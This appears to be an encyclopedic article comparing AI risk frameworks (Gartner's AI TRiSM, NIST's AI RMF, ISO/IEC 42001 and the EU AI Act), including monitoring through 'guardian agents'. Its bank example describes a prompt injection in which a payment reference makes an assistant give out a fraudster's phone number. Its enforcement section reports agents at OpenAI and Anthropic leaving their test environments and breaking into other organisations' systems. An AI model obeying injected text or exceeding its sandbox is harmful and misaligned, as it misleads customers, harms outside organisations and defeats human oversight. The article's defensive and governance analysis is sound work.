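# Trust, risk and security management frameworks for artificial intelligence: what they cover and what they leave out

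## What are AI trust, risk and security management frameworks?

AI trust, risk and security management frameworks are published sets of duties, steps or controls for managing the risks of artificial intelligence. Some are laws, while others are voluntary standards, free guidance from a government agency, lists of known attacks, or a research firm's scheme for sorting products. The term comes from Gartner, a research and advisory company that abbreviates its own framework to AI TRiSM, but legislators and standards bodies cover many of the same topics under other names.

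### Why ordinary software controls fall short

A control is a specific measure to reduce a risk, such as an access limit, a review step or a filter on a program's output. Most software controls are designed for programs that do the same thing every time until someone edits the code. A tester checks the program, a manager approves the release, and a log records later changes.

All of that still applies to AI. *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk management framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, includes privacy and the security of the underlying hardware and software among the risks that AI shares with other programs. But an appendix lists fourteen risks that are new or larger with AI, and several of them weaken the assumption that a program stays the same after it is tested.

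AI systems are hard to test partly because their outputs vary. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) lists non-deterministic behaviour first among the differences between AI governance and traditional IT governance. A language model usually picks each next word partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose a bank's assistant misstates a fee once in every 1,000 times it is asked. A tester who asks once has a 99.9% chance of seeing the right answer, but a bank that receives 50,000 such questions a month will misinform about 50 customers. Testers therefore have to ask the same question many times to estimate how often the answer is wrong.

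An AI system's behaviour also depends on data and context. NIST warns in an appendix that training data may not represent the setting in which an organisation uses the system, and that the data may become outdated. Practitioners call it drift when a system's inputs or behaviour change over time in a way that makes earlier test results unreliable. Drift can happen even if nobody changes the code. NIST also admits that testers have trouble deciding what to test.

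A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, whereas conventional programs mostly keep the two apart in ways programmers know how to enforce. This allows prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system reads so that the system follows them. A password check does not help much when the hostile text arrives through a channel the organisation opened on purpose. In 2023 NIST judged that earlier guidance did not comprehensively address attacks on machine learning, including evasion (inputs that trick a model into a wrong result) and model extraction (copying a model by using its answers). Newer security catalogues have since filled part of this gap.

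### What the three words mean

Risk has the most exact definition. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the same framework, defines it as the probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences, which may be good or bad. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the online text of the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines risk more narrowly, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Both definitions allow for residual risk, the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its controls. NIST deliberately lets each organisation decide how much residual risk is acceptable, within the laws and norms that apply to it.

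Trust has a less settled meaning. NIST writes mostly about trustworthiness, the properties of a system that would justify relying on it. It names seven groups of these properties: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; workings and outputs that people can understand; privacy protection; and fairness, including the management of harmful bias. Validity and reliability are the basis for the others. Gadekallu, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI*, instead describe the aim as inducing trust in people so that more of them rely on AI services. A company could increase trust without making its system more trustworthy, for example by giving a chatbot a warmer tone without changing how often it is wrong.

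NIST uses "security" to mean protecting a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability from unauthorised access and use. Security includes resilience, the ability to return to normal after something unexpected goes wrong. Safety, a different property, means that a system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment, whether or not an attacker is involved. Since NIST treats security as part of trustworthiness, while Gartner's name lists trust and security side by side, trust, risk and security are better read as overlapping than as separate.

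A hypothetical case shows the overlap. A bank's customer-service assistant can read a customer's recent transactions. A fraudster sends the customer one cent and uses the payment's reference field to tell the assistant to give out the fraudster's phone number as the bank's fraud line. When the customer asks about the odd payment, the assistant processes the reference text along with everything else and includes that number in its reply.

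To the security team, this is a prompt injection, because an outsider changed what the system does without breaking into anything. It is equally a failure of trust, because the customer received a false answer under the bank's name with nothing to mark it as false. It also involves a risk decision, because someone at the bank let the assistant read free text from strangers, whether or not they had estimated the likely harm. Blocking that one telephone number would close the incident, but the assistant would still be allowed to read such text.

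Regulators already spread such a case over several headings. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises US national banks, has written a framework for its examiners that covers customer service among other uses of AI. It has separate parts on cybersecurity, testing, performance monitoring and vendor risk, and the one-cent payment could plausibly come up under all four. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice about a report on a meeting of more than 400 participants, instead counts both attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as incidents.

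The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of 29 September 2026 that replaces "artificial intelligence" with this term in federal usage. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, and Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still write "AI". In the OCC and NIST documents of that autumn, SI means ordinary AI, not a machine that surpasses the best human minds.

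### Five kinds of framework

The frameworks differ most usefully in what they govern.

- Law governs a product and its uses. The EU AI Act attaches duties to an AI system according to its intended purpose and to each company's role in supplying or using it. A chatbot that answers questions about fees attracts fairly light transparency duties, whereas a system that assesses creditworthiness counts as high-risk and carries most of the Act's requirements.
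- A management standard governs an organisation's processes. ISO/IEC 42001, from the two main international standards bodies, sets requirements for a management system: the policies, roles, processes and reviews through which an organisation handles AI, as distinct from any one product.
- Voluntary guidance governs a risk process. NIST's framework offers outcomes to aim for when an organisation identifies, measures and treats risks. No one has to follow it, and NIST issues no certificate to those who do.
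- A security catalogue covers threats and controls. Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST draft, sorts attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and describes mitigations. The draft concentrates on attacks against AI agents (systems that take actions through software tools over several steps, with limited human direction), according to the announcement by NIST (2026), which invites comments until 18 December 2026.
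- An analyst framework covers a class of tools to buy. Gartner's *Tackling Trust, Risk and Security in AI Models* groups technologies by function and advises organisations to implement "AI TRiSM technology" to enforce their policies. That advice may be sound, but it comes in the vocabulary of a market, and none of the other four kinds is so directly about purchasing.

These kinds of framework overlap. NIST produced two of the five examples, and the OCC's document for examiners draws on nearly every kind. The safety policies of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are a separate kind of document, in which a company sets conditions for its own models. They are relevant here only where outsiders have reviewed a developer's claims about systems in use.

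One organisation can fall under several frameworks at once. According to Dhiman, a technical programme manager, the usual result is that lawyers read the AI Act, security staff pursue the ISO standard, risk teams adopt NIST, and each group keeps its own inventory and risk register. The common remedy is a crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another. This saves work because a bank that logs its assistant's replies, for example, could offer the same log as evidence under all three frameworks.

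Dhiman objects that crosswalks make the frameworks look interchangeable when they differ in legal force, in what they govern and in how they treat risk. The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk mostly by checking its purpose against a list, while NIST asks the organisation to assess risk in context. Two entries in the same row of a crosswalk can therefore require different judgements. Dhiman's own scheme for uniting the three frameworks is a conceptual design that has not been tested in the field, but the objection does not depend on it, and readers can check the objection against the frameworks' definitions.

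### A short chronology

Gadekallu and colleagues trace the history to 2018, when the European Commission announced an AI strategy and asked a group of more than 50 experts to write ethical guidelines, which came out in 2019. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. NIST released its framework in January 2023, ISO/IEC 42001 followed in December of that year, and NIST added a companion profile for generative AI in July 2024. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 but applies in stages. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives February 2025 for the first prohibitions, August 2025 for the rules on general-purpose models and August 2026 for the start of enforcement. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an alert from the law firm White & Case, reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed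 the duties for high-risk systems. Those duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as credit assessment and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate. According to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, and a revised version of the framework is in progress. The draft catalogue of attacks appeared on 9 November 2026.

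### Who answers for a system, and to whom

The AI Act distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. If the bank buys a finished assistant and runs it under the maker's brand, the maker is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank commissions an assistant and launches it under the bank's name, the bank appears to be the provider under the wording of the definition. The customer is neither a provider nor a deployer in either case.

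The split matters because each side sees only part of the risk. NIST observes that developers often do not know how others will use their systems, and that deployers may not recognise risks in their particular use that the developer never considered. In the one-cent case, the maker of the underlying model had no reason to think about payment references, and the bank may not have known how readily the model follows instructions in that field.

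Managing a risk is also different from assuring someone that it is managed. To manage the one-cent risk, the bank might let the assistant give out only telephone numbers on an approved list. Assurance is checked evidence that a system or organisation meets a stated claim. Here, that evidence would be the list, the test results and the logs, once an auditor or regulator has reviewed them. Either can exist without the other, since a team may fix the fault without recording it, or keep complete records for a control that does not work.

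Certification and conformity assessment support different claims. Certification is a statement by an outside body that an organisation or product meets a standard. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which Dhiman says typically lasts three years with an audit each year, supports a claim about the bank's processes, but not the claim that this assistant quotes the right fees. Conformity assessment under the AI Act is more specific, because it is the procedure for showing that a particular high-risk system meets the legal requirements. It need not be done by an outside body. The Act has a separate term for bodies that carry out third-party assessments, and its definition of a "substantial modification" refers to an initial assessment by the provider.

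NIST and the AI Act also both call for evidence from before and after a system's release. NIST wants testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which it calls TEVV, throughout a system's life. Under the AI Act, "testing data" is used to confirm a system's expected performance before it reaches the market, and a "post-market monitoring system" collects experience from its use so that the provider can see when something needs correcting. NIST wants checks at both stages because laboratory measurements may differ from the risks that emerge in real settings, and because some risks are dormant early on and grow later.

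Before launch, the bank's staff can put thousands of questions to the assistant and try every attack they know of. They cannot try attacks that fraudsters have not yet invented, and by the time those appear, the bank's fees and perhaps the model itself will have changed. That leaves post-deployment monitoring, which is any measurement of a system after it has entered at least partial real use. It relies on telemetry, the logs, traces and usage measures that a running system produces. Testers usually have the right answers to compare against, but the logs contain the assistant's replies to real customers, which nobody has marked as right or wrong.

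## How does Gartner's AI TRiSM framework work?

AI TRiSM is Gartner's list of the technical functions an organisation needs to enforce its AI policies while its systems are running. Gartner has regrouped the list several times since 2021, so accurate descriptions written a year apart can seem to describe different frameworks.

### Origins and the four pillars

The term "AI TRiSM" dates from about 2021. In June 2021, *How to Make AI Trustworthy* (Moore, 2021), written for Gartner, described "two new risk management pillars" to add to existing security measures but did not use the name. A Gartner blog post, reprinted as FutureCIO's *How far can you trust your AI?*, then announced that the firm was about to publish its first market guide to AI TRiSM. The post links to a Gartner report that Smarsh's *Applying AI* dates to 26 July 2021, and the software company Diveplane (2021) was already advertising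 its place in the guide on 28 September, so Gartner most likely published the guide between those dates. The anonymous AI security wiki ai-era.pages.dev dates the term to 2023, possibly because in October 2022 Gartner (2022) named AI TRiSM one of its ten strategic technology trends for 2023, which gave the term a much larger audience.

The blog post attributed companies' neglect of AI risk to three causes. Legal, compliance, security and development teams were each responsible for part of the problem. Most companies were struggling to get any model into production, so they left safeguards for later. Since few companies monitored their models after release, they had no evidence that anything was going wrong.

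Avivah Litan, the analyst who started this line of research according to Gartner's *Avivah Litan*, a staff profile, named four groups of techniques in an early definition. Litan, in *What It Takes to Make AI Safe and Effective*, listed explainability, privacy, model operations and resistance to adversarial attack. Later writers call these groups pillars:

- Explainability covers ways of showing why a model produced a given output. Some lists put model monitoring here instead, and Gartner (2023) asked about monitoring as a separate type of tool when it surveyed 150 IT and security leaders.
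- Model operations, or ModelOps, covers how an organisation tests, approves, releases, updates and retires its models.
- Application security covers defences against people who try to manipulate or copy a model.
- Model privacy covers protection of the data that trains a model or passes through it.

The pillars suit a bank that trains its own credit model better than one that rents a language model, because the first bank holds the training data, can examine the model and decides when to replace it. By 2024, renting was common. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* (2024) lists ChatGPT first among the reasons for the demand for AI TRiSM. According to Gartner's analysts, companies using hosted language models had no built-in way to filter inputs and outputs, and they relied on licence terms to keep their data confidential. Office software with built-in AI often did not let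 outside tools enforce a company's rules. Such customers can do little about a model's inner workings, but they can check each question and answer, which is probably why inspecting live traffic became central to the next version of the framework.

### Four layers, not five

Gartner published that version in a market guide of February 2025. Monitaur's *Market guide for AI trust, risk, and security management (TRiSM)*, a vendor's download page, reproduces the definition, which has four layers:

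- AI governance records what AI the organisation has, who owns it, how risky it is and what it is for.
- AI runtime inspection and enforcement checks live requests, answers and actions against policy, and stops those that break it.
- Information governance settles which data an AI system may reach, and on whose behalf.
- Infrastructure and stack is the technical environment in which the models run.

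Gartner considers the top two new to AI and the bottom two traditional technology applied to AI.

Gartner defines AI TRiSM as having four layers. Gartner (2025) wrote of "four layers of technical capabilities" in August 2025, and TechTarget's *Understanding the AI trust, risk and security management market* (2025), which advertises a Gartner report from that November, gives the same number. Some accounts, including one from the vendor PointGuard AI, count five. The extra layer comes from Gartner's introductory article, which lists "five key technology functions", the fifth being traditional protection that is not specific to AI, such as network security. The four layers depend on this protection, which a company needs whether or not it uses AI.

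The 2025 guide also sets mandatory product features, which Gomstyn and Jonker reproduce in *What is AI TRiSM?* A product must supply a catalogue of all AI in use, including AI embedded in bought software, and a map of the data that each system draws on. It must evaluate systems before and after release and inspect them at run time. Explainability was one of the four pillars but is not one of these features. Fairness is still a stated aim of the framework, but no mandatory feature is devoted to it.

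### One request through the layers

Suppose a bank employee asks the bank's internal assistant to summarise a draft merger agreement. *A Guide to AI TRiSM*, by Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI TRiSM controls, traces a request like this.

1. The control system looks up the assistant in the catalogue. It retrieves the risk score, the configuration and the approved uses, including any limits on confidential deal information.
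2. It compares the document's classification with the employee's permissions. If the employee has no clearance for the deal, the request ends here. It also ends here if someone has saved the draft in a general team folder where it does not belong.
3. Several policy engines, each looking for one type of problem, examine the request, the text handed to the model and the model's raw answer. One looks for leaked deal terms, another for invented or mistaken statements, a third for content that breaks company rules.
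4. Each engine produces a score, and the system blends the scores into one. It blocks an answer with a high score, holds one with a medium score for human review, and returns one with a low score to the employee.
5. It logs the request, the score, the action taken and any referral to a reviewer. The governance team can use these records to revise the catalogue and the policies.

The infrastructure layer stores the logs and supplies the gateways that route traffic through the policy engines, but it has no step of its own.

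One weakness in this sequence is that the inspection depends on how the data was classified, as Palo Alto Networks acknowledges it does. If somebody has labelled the merger draft as an ordinary memo, the engines have no basis for treating its contents as secret.

The other weak point is how the system blends the scores, which can determine whether a bank with every layer in place stops a leak. Suppose the three engines score an answer at 0.9 for leakage, 0.1 for errors and 0.1 for rule-breaking, and the bank blocks anything above 0.7 and releases anything below 0.4. If the system averages the scores, the result is about 0.37 and the employee receives the leaked terms. If it takes the highest score instead, it blocks the answer.

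The one-cent payment from the previous section would pass the permission check, because customers are allowed to see their own transactions. Only run-time inspection could catch it, by detecting either an instruction in the payment reference or an unfamiliar telephone number in the reply.

### Guardian agents

In June 2025, Litan argued that human reviewers cannot keep pace with AI agents that communicate and act at machine speed. As a remedy, Gartner (2025) promoted guardian agents, which are AI systems that supervise other AI systems. Gartner described three uses for them: as reviewers, they check AI-generated content; as monitors, they track actions so that a person or another system can follow up; and as protectors, they change or block actions as they happen.

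Gartner followed with a market guide for guardian agents in February 2026. It describes these agents as "a blend of AI governance and AI runtime controls", as quoted in ai-era.pages.dev's *Gartner AI TRiSM*, though writers often place them in the runtime layer. The requirements fit Gartner's description: according to ai-era.pages.dev's *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)*, a detailed summary, a product must make agents visible and traceable, evaluate them continuously, and enforce policy at run time. A tool that only monitors no longer qualifies, although monitoring was one of the three uses of guardian agents eight months earlier.

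Gartner divides the work between "sentinels", which gather context and assess the state of each agent, and "operatives", which use that information to intervene. In a bank, a sentinel might record that the customer-service assistant may read transactions but may not change an address, and an operative would stop it from trying. Gartner recommends judging an action first by a fixed rule, which uses the fewest resources, then by comparing the agent's behaviour with its normal pattern, and only then by using a language model. An approved list of telephone numbers, as in the one-cent case, is a fixed rule and needs no AI.

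Gartner also argues that companies need guardian agents independent of the platforms on which their other agents run. A cloud provider can supervise agents on its own systems, but it cannot see what they do when they call a tool or delegate a task elsewhere. The argument is sound, but independence does not solve the practical problem that agent platforms still lack standard interfaces. Gartner admits this, according to an article by the vendor Orchid Security in The Hacker News (2026), which also quotes Gartner's description of current deployments as "mainly prototypes or pilots".

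A guardian that uses a language model to read hostile text can be manipulated by that text. Gartner proposes five controls on the guardians: minimal access rights, filtering of their inputs and outputs, limits on what they can do (with a way to undo it), continuous observation, and permanent logs. These are mostly familiar security measures, and relying on them is more sensible than adding further supervisors. However, they don't measure how often a guardian is wrong. The bank would know how often its guardian intervened, but if it never did, the bank couldn't tell whether the agents were behaving well or the guardian was missing every violation.

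In June 2025, Gartner forecast that guardian agents would make up at least 10 to 15% of the market for AI agents by 2030. In the February 2026 guide, the figure was at least 6%. Gartner may have measured the market differently, but the difference is a reason for caution about its better-known prediction of a 50% improvement in adoption, business goals and user acceptance (Gartner, 2023).

### What scholars did with it

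Habbal and co-authors brought the framework into the academic literature with a 2024 review of its applications and challenges, published in *Expert Systems with Applications*. Gomstyn and Jonker cite the review for the view that AI TRiSM helps healthcare and finance by improving model monitoring and guarding against attacks and unauthorised access. They also cite its example of a Danish business body that ran fairness tests on models overseeing financial transactions. Organisations ran fairness tests before Gartner coined the term, so the example is better evidence for the tests than for the framework. The review is now mainly of historical interest because it came out before Gartner introduced either the layers or guardian agents.

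Raza, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *TRiSM for Agentic AI*, extended the framework to groups of AI agents built on language models. They searched for work from January 2022 to May 2025, shortlisted 250 papers and kept 180. They organise the material by the framework's earlier pillars, though inconsistently. The abstract gives the number of pillars as four but lists five: explainability, ModelOps, security, privacy and governance. Their four classes of risk are adversarial attacks, data leakage, collusion between agents, and behaviour that emerges from agents' interactions.

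Raza and colleagues also propose two measures. The Component Synergy Score is meant to show how well agents work together, by counting or weighting their "effective interactions". Tool Utilization Efficacy is meant to show whether an agent picks the right software tool and gives it the right inputs. Their evaluation section describes both measures in words, without formulas. If an agent makes 20 tool calls, choosing the right tool in 18 and supplying the right inputs in 15, its Tool Utilization Efficacy could be 0.83 (the average of the two rates) or 0.68 (their product), because the description fits both. The synergy score is difficult to calculate mainly because somebody must first decide which interactions were effective.

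They do give a formula for a third measure, a trustworthiness score:

*T* = (*C* + *R* + *I*) / *S*

Here *C* is the accuracy of the agent's outputs, *R* is their consistency over time, *I* is the agent's alignment with the user, and *S* is how much it pursues its own goals over the user's. Because *S* is the divisor, a small difference in it can outweigh larger differences in the other three. An agent with 0.9 for each of *C*, *R* and *I* and 0.5 for *S* scores 5.4, while an agent with only 0.5 for each of the first three but 0.25 for *S* scores 6.0.

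Raza and colleagues did not test these measures. They describe their work as a conceptual survey without benchmark evaluations and warn that a single composite score can hide a specific weakness. The measures are therefore suggestions about what to count, and a bank could not yet use them to compare two products.

Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues also use the framework to sort problems in a more recent paper, *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (2026). They take 31 known kinds of technical debt in AI (shortcuts that make a system harder to maintain later), work out what each might look like in systems of agents, and then discuss the consequences under AI TRiSM's headings. Neither this paper nor the one by Raza and colleagues measures whether adopting the framework reduces the problems it sorts.

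### A framework or a market?

The main objection to AI TRiSM is that it describes things to buy. The ai-era.pages.dev wiki calls it "less a technical framework and more a procurement-organization lens", and Gartner's own publications give that view considerable support. The 2025 definition describes a market, and the 2024 entry ends with a list of sample vendors. In June 2026 Gartner (2026) compared AI governance platforms from 13 companies on 13 capabilities, and in September, according to the vendor F5, it published its first chart of companies that sell AI application security. Gartner says it does not endorse the vendors it covers, but it can still encourage readers to think they need to buy a product to solve their problem.

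Gartner writes its full AI TRiSM guides for paying clients, and many other readers get them from vendors that appear in them. Monitaur, for instance, offers the 2025 guide for a limited time and mentions that Gartner names the company as a representative vendor. Much of the free explanation of AI TRiSM therefore comes from companies that sell products for it. ISO also charges for its standards, but each standard is a fixed text that an auditor can use to certify a company. Gartner revises its categories as the market changes, which helps buyers but makes the framework harder to use for anyone who needs stable requirements.

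In the framework's defence, it sets requirements for the running system. A bank could follow NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, which mainly concern its processes, while its assistant keeps sending out a fraudster's telephone number. AI TRiSM requires a mechanism that checks the reply before the customer sees it and can block it. Gartner's governance steps also tell companies to establish accountability and policy, then compile an inventory, then address data classification and access, before buying AI TRiSM technology.

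Given this defence, the four layers are a useful checklist for anyone designing controls, including someone who builds them without buying a product. They are not a basis for assurance, because a requirement to inspect every answer does not establish how many bad answers the inspection catches. To find out, the bank would have to plant known violations among ordinary requests and count how many its filters stopped, as well as how many harmless answers they held back. At 50,000 requests a month, a filter that wrongly holds 1% of harmless answers would send the bank's reviewers about 500 of them each month.

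## How do the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act differ?

Gartner's framework, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are voluntary, while the EU AI Act is law and carries fines. Dhiman argues that the ISO standard is for running an organisation's AI governance, NIST's framework is for handling risk, and the Act sets legal obligations. A bank can do well on one of these three and badly on another.

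### NIST: a process for handling risk

The core of NIST's framework is four functions, which NIST divides into categories and subcategories. Most subcategories describe an outcome, such as a documented purpose for the system, and leave the organisation to decide how to reach it.

- Govern settles who is responsible for AI, which policies apply and how much risk the organisation will accept.
- Map establishes what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong in that setting.
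- Measure tests and tracks those risks, with numbers where possible.
- Manage decides which risks to reduce, accept or avoid, and prepares for failures.

NIST applies Govern to all of an organisation's risk management and the other three functions, Map, Measure and Manage, to particular systems. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) says that the actions are not a checklist and need not follow a fixed order. A bank could therefore start by measuring a credit model it already uses, find that the scores are unreliable for self-employed applicants, and then turn to Map to consider whether the model should score them at all.

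The bank decides what to measure by working through NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. For a credit model, it asks, for example, whether the score predicts repayment, whether an applicant could manipulate it, whether staff can explain a refusal, and whether equally reliable borrowers get equal treatment. NIST treats accountability and transparency as relating to all the other characteristics.

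The characteristics can also conflict. A lender may have to choose between a model that ranks applicants slightly better and one whose refusals staff can explain. NIST leaves that choice to the organisation.

Voluntary guidance can gain legal weight when other institutions adopt it. According to Dhiman, US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat NIST's framework as an expected baseline. Colorado's original AI law recognised both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026, so companies cannot rely on such recognition to last.

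### ISO/IEC 42001: a system for running the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 follows the plan-do-check-act cycle that ISO also uses in its standards for quality and information security. In the planning stage, an organisation decides which of its AI activities the management system covers, defines its leaders' responsibilities and assesses its risks. It then applies its controls, checks whether they work through measurement and internal audit, and corrects those that do not. A company that already holds an ISO certificate for information security will find most of this familiar and can reuse many of its existing procedures.

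ISO/IEC 42001 sets out two assessments that are easy to confuse. The risk assessment in Clause 6.1 covers risks the organisation has to manage, while the AI system impact assessment covers consequences for individuals, groups and society. Dhiman says the standard requires an impact assessment where those consequences could be serious. Suppose a credit model refuses too many people who would have repaid. The bank loses some interest, which may look minor in a risk register, but a refused applicant may lose the chance to buy a home.

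Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 contains 38 controls grouped under nine objectives. They cover areas such as the data used for AI, the system life cycle and relations with suppliers. Three other annexes give guidance on the controls, list sources of AI risk such as drift, and discuss how the standard applies in different sectors.

An organisation does not have to adopt all 38 controls. It records which ones apply in a Statement of Applicability and gives reasons for leaving out the others. Two certified banks can therefore run different controls. They can also set different scopes. One might include its credit model in the management system, while the other includes only its customer-service assistant. Anyone relying on a certificate should read the scope and the statement first.

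ISO/IEC 42001 contains no definition of unacceptable risk. Dhiman notes that context, contracts or law must supply one.

### The EU AI Act: duties set by purpose

The AI Act sorts systems into four tiers, mostly by purpose. It bans a short list of practices, places most of its requirements on high-risk systems, requires transparency from a third group that includes chatbots, and leaves the rest largely unregulated. A system can be high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants or managing critical infrastructure. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that the EU laws listed in Annex I already regulate.

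Articles 9 to 15 contain the main requirements for a high-risk system:

- Article 9 requires a risk-management system.
- Article 10 sets quality criteria for training, validation and testing data, and requires checks for bias.
- Articles 11 to 13 require technical documentation, automatic logs and information for deployers.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system.
- Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

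The provider must then put the system through a conformity assessment, which it carries out itself for most Annex III uses. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that currently involve notified bodies, the outside assessors that national authorities designate. An AI component in a regulated product goes through that product's existing procedure, which may involve an outside assessor.

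That regulation, an amendment usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Council of the EU gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to EEAS's *Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline rules*. The EU justifies the delay by pointing out that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

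The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the postponed uses but warns organisations against treating the Omnibus as a general pause. The amendments also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. According to Dhiman, those bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

A high-risk system that a provider lawfully puts on the market or into service before the duties begin is also exempt from them, as long as its design does not change significantly. A lender that launches a credit model in November 2027 might therefore avoid requirements that apply to a competitor launching a month later. The regulation's explanatory recital on this point refers to changes in "design" but does not settle whether retraining a model on new data would count. If it does, lenders could lose the exemption quickly, because they retrain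 their models fairly often.

### Monitoring and incident reports

*Article 72*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, including after launch, to judge whether it still meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and related provisions. Where relevant, the provider must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems, for example when a credit model uses income figures that another model has extracted from payslips.

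The provider describes its method in a post-market monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation. The Commission must publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for Annex III systems. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose one common template, so each provider can fit the plan to its own system, though plans will probably be harder to compare.

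Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). A serious incident is one that causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment (Springlex, an unofficial copy of the law). An authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report (activeMind.legal, *Article 73*).

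The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists the aims as early detection, accountability, quick action and public trust. It gives August 2026 as the start date, which may still be formally correct because the Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX. But both articles apply to high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so the articles appear to have no systems to apply to until December 2027.

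### General-purpose models and the research exemption

The Act already applies to general-purpose AI models, which companies build into many different products. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties of these models' developers since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

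The first dispute over these powers concerns AI agents that their developers were still testing. In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. OpenAI disclosed a breach of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its model had attacked three organisations.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. A Commission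 spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers lab incidents. The Act exempts research activities, and some lawyers argue that this puts testing outside the AI Office's reach. Bloomberg's sources disagreed, saying the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

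The Act's wording partly supports each side. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, but it does not exclude testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that leaves a closed test has reached the real world. However, the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these agents to enter other companies' systems. In the AI Office's favour, Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. The word "development" would seem to add nothing there if everything before release were exempt.

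That makes the AI Office's position at least plausible for a company that already sells such models, but neither the Commission nor a court has decided the question. If the exemption applies, the Act will not cover a stage at which a system can already harm outsiders. NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 both cover development and testing, so the voluntary documents would be broader than the law on this point.

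### One credit-scoring system under all three

Suppose an EU bank builds a model to score loan applicants and uses it on its own customers, which makes the bank both provider and deployer under the AI Act. Before launch, it tests the model on past borrowers who repaid their loans. The model would have refused 10 of every 100 of these borrowers in a larger ethnic group and 20 of every 100 in a smaller one. The test leaves out past applicants the bank turned down, because the bank never learned whether they would have repaid.

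Under NIST's framework, the bank would have mapped unequal treatment as a risk before running this test. It now compares the ten-point gap with the tolerance it set under the Govern function. It can adjust the model, add human review for borderline refusals, decide not to launch, or accept the gap if the law allows. The bank records the results, its decision and the reasons in a risk register. NIST does not check any of this and imposes no penalty, although a regulator or a court might later ask to see the register.

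Under ISO/IEC 42001, the bank has to show that it dealt with the gap through a working process. Its files should contain a risk assessment, an assessment of the effect on applicants, the name of the person responsible and a record of what the bank did. A certification auditor examines the process and a sample of records, which may not include this model. If the auditor finds that the bank ignored its own procedure, it must correct the fault and could eventually lose its certificate. The auditor may have no objection if the bank followed the procedure and recorded its reasons for accepting the gap.

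The AI Act classes the model as high-risk because it assesses creditworthiness, whatever the test shows. Once the duties apply, the bank must examine its data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take suitable measures against it. It therefore needs to know each applicant's group, but EU law gives data on ethnicity special protection. A new Article 4a permits the bank to use such data where bias testing strictly requires it and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The bank must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

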